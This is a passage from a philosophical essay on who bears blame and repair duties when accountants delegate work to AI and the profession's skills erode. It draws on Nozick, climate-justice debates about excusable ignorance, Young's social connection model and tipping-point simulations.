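When everyone else follows the first accountant, the damage requires her and at least 39 others. She therefore tips the outcome whenever at least 39 others come before her in the random order, which happens in 61 of her 100 possible positions. In a chain like Granovetter's riot, the damage requires all of the first 40 accountants but does not depend on the last 60. The first 40 then bear more responsibility than the rest, but the first accountant bears no more than the fortieth.

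Delegators also bear unequal responsibility when one decides for more people than the others do. If an employer decides for 25 of the accountants and the other 75 decide independently, the employer's share of responsibility is about 33%, more than its 25% of the workforce.

These figures measure influence, which is only one part of blame. The first accountant gets 61% even if she didn't know anyone was watching her. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value can give the most blame to whoever contributes most to a shared task, which may not match people's sense of who is responsible. The 61% also assumes that nobody else would have started the trend if she had refused.

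### Does the fault pass back to the first?

An argument about property implies more blame for whoever goes first. John Locke held that people may take unowned land if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a person, Z, who finds too little left to take. Y took the last available piece and left Z worse off, so Y should not have taken it. But then X, who took the piece before, left Y with nothing that Y could rightly take, so X was wrong too. The same reasoning makes each earlier taking wrong, back to that of A, who took the first piece when there was land for everyone.

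This argument applies to delegation only if delegating uses something up. Delegating can use up the room to delegate safely, though it does not use up AI itself. Suppose the accountants keep their skill as long as no more than 39 of them delegate. The 39th to delegate then leaves the next accountant unable to do so without causing harm, and by this argument the fault passes back to the first who delegated.

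A limit on total carbon emissions works in much the same way, but safe places to delegate are easier to restore. If an accountant goes back to manual work before the profession tips, she frees her place, whereas carbon dioxide can stay in the air for decades after a factory closes. More training could also add safe places, and a better AI could remove some. If skill declines steadily, there is no last safe place, so the chain cannot start.

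Nozick thinks the argument overlooks a distinction even in the case of land. Z can no longer own a piece of land, but may still be able to use what remains unowned. If only the loss of use counts as a wrong, Y has not wronged Z and the argument fails at its first step. The fortieth accountant is like Z, because she can no longer delegate safely but can still work as she always has. But a trainee with no teacher and a caller with no telephone line have lost something they need to use. Their complaint is mainly against whoever stopped the training or closed the line, although earlier delegators may have made those decisions more likely.

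Nozick's version of Locke's condition also does not count harm from ordinary competition. An accountant who loses her clients to a cheaper rival who uses AI has no complaint under it, so anyone who thinks this competition wrongs her needs a different principle.

Nozick does not conclude that taking the first unowned piece of something vital was wrong, even if one person ends up owning all of it. The first taking, combined with all the later purchases and other acts, breaks the condition. On this view, an early delegator did no wrong by going first, but she may have to limit what she does once the combined effect is clear.

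In another of Nozick's examples, a man owns a water hole in a desert, and all the other water holes dry up. He now has a duty not to charge whatever he likes, even though he did not cause the drought. Similarly, the only firm still able to train accountants might have a duty to do so at a reasonable price. Nozick notes that the case would be different if the man's own precautions had kept his water hole from drying up. So a firm that had paid for years to keep its manual skills could fairly charge more than one that had never got round to installing the software.

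### Lessons from old carbon emissions

Philosophers of climate change have argued for decades about whether people are responsible for harm they did before anyone understood it. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, reports that many of them accept ignorance as an excuse for emissions before 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel published its first report. About half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came before then.

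There is no clear date after which people who delegate to AI can be said to have known that they were causing harm. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues warned of gradual disempowerment, but nobody has yet shown that a threshold exists, so even a late delegator can say that she knew only of a possible harm. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) thinks people who knew of a risk should not be charged as much as people who knew of the harm itself, but he finds no obvious answer to how much less they should pay.

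Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, argues that the excuse of ignorance confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to punish factory owners who could not have known what their coal smoke was doing, for example by charging them double or triple the damage. But it is fair to make them pay for the damage itself, because leaving a mess for other people to clean up treats those people as servants. By this reasoning, early delegators could owe something towards retraining even if nobody can blame them for the loss.

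Caney considers this too harsh. If someone hurt people on the other side of the world by treading on a patch of ground, and could not have known it, it would be unfair to make her pay for all the harm. Her complaint is much weaker if she profited from treading there, so Caney would make ignorant polluters pay for the harm they caused, up to the amount they gained. Suppose two accountants each did £8,000 of damage to their profession's training by using AI before anyone knew of the problem. If one gained £5,000 from using it and the other gained £20,000, the first would owe £5,000 and the second the full £8,000.

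This still leaves £3,000 of the first accountant's damage unpaid. Caney would have the people best able to pay cover such shortfalls, and would ask more of those whose wealth came from the harmful activity than of equally rich people whose wealth did not.

Bell (2011), in *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance*, also appeals to the benefits of emissions. According to García-Portela, Bell holds that emissions can be unjust from a "time-neutral perspective", regardless of what the emitters could have known. But García-Portela doubts that appealing to benefits avoids the problem of ignorance, because the same concerns about fairness can arise again. For example, an accountant who spent her £5,000 years ago could not have known that anyone would ask for it.

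Another way around the excuse of ignorance is to ask what people would have done if they had known. Bowman (2024), in *Duties of Corrective Justice and Historical Emissions*, argues that past emitters probably owe repair for some of their emissions because they would probably have produced them even if they had known. A warning did not reduce demand among the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' study, which is some evidence that knowledge would not have stopped AI users either. But those parents were worried about other teenagers getting ahead, and the first delegators had fewer rivals to fear. Caney also objects that people who never had a fair chance to act rightly should not have to answer for a wrong they did not commit.

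Ignorance excuses most early delegators only until they learn of the risk. Shue points out that industrial countries kept polluting after they learned of the damage. Similarly, an accountant who began using AI in 2023 and still uses it today now knows about the risk, so her ignorance in 2023 does not excuse what she does now.

### Developers, employers and governments

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) gives the past less weight. Its "social connection model" concerns harms such as sweatshop labour, to which millions of people contribute through ordinary acts like buying a shirt. Under this model, everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much they should do depends on four factors, which do not include when they joined: their power over the system, the privilege they gain from it, their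 interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

On these criteria, the first and last users differ much less from each other than either does from the company that supplies the AI. For instance, the supplier sets the price. Lambiotte simulated a population that mostly worked by hand while the benefit of AI was 0.6. The benefit then doubled temporarily, as it might if prices were cut, and returned to 0.6. People always went back to manual work after a boost of 15 weeks, but after 17 weeks they were always still relying on AI when the simulation ended. These durations again assume that people reconsider about once a week, and they are only illustrative because nobody has fitted the model to real data. But a supplier that cut prices this way would have chosen how long the offer lasted, while each user would only have been responding to a good offer.

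Suppliers may also know more than their customers. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, discusses people who bought a car because official tests showed low emissions, when the manufacturer had fooled the testing equipment. The buyers' ignorance was excusable. If an AI company found and hid evidence that its product eroded accountants' skills, even its most recent customers would have the same excuse, but the company would not.

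Employers often decide for their staff whether to use AI. An accountant whose manager told her to use AI or leave is a late delegator only in the sense that she operates the tool. Her employer may be under pressure from rivals, but it decides whether to spend some of the savings on training.

Governments have less excuse than other delegators, early or late. A tax office has no competitors, so it cannot claim that it would have lost customers by refusing to delegate. It can also turn millions of people into delegators by closing its human services. A government can require every firm to keep training people, which no single firm can do.

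Lambiotte's results suggest that suppliers can do most before a population tips, through the design and pricing of their tools, while employers and governments can do more afterwards by paying for retraining. Tools that keep users practising slow the loss of skill, so a price cut has to last longer to lock a population in. These tools do not change how far the benefit of AI must fall before a population that has lost its skill goes back, but faster relearning does. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so the benefit does not have to fall nearly as far.

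Users still bear some responsibility. Young thinks the victims of an unjust system share responsibility for changing it, because they have the strongest interest in doing so. A trainee who cannot find a teacher has little power alone, but she could press for training through a union or a professional body.

Shared responsibility can also let the guilty off lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the blame of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so chose to continue the Iraq war. A company that hid evidence of harm should likewise face blame as well as an invitation to help. Blame and repair therefore need separate judgements. If Caney's limit applies to people who could not have known, and Young's criteria apply to everyone, the results might look like this:

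| Delegator or supplier | Blame for the loss | Duty to help repair it |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant who delegated before anyone knew of the risk | Little or none | Limited, and no more than she gained |
| An accountant who knew of the risk but would have lost her job by refusing | Little | Small, such as supporting a joint return to manual work |
| An employer that knew of the risk and stopped training to raise its profits | Heavy | Large |
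| A supplier that hid evidence of skill loss | Heaviest | Large |
| A government that could not have foreseen the loss but can pay for training | None | Large |

Any rich country can pay for a sea wall, but money alone will not restore the skill of preparing tax returns. Only people who still have the skill can teach it, and many of them will have refused to delegate. It would be unfair to make them bear the cost as well, so those who gained from delegation should pay them to teach.
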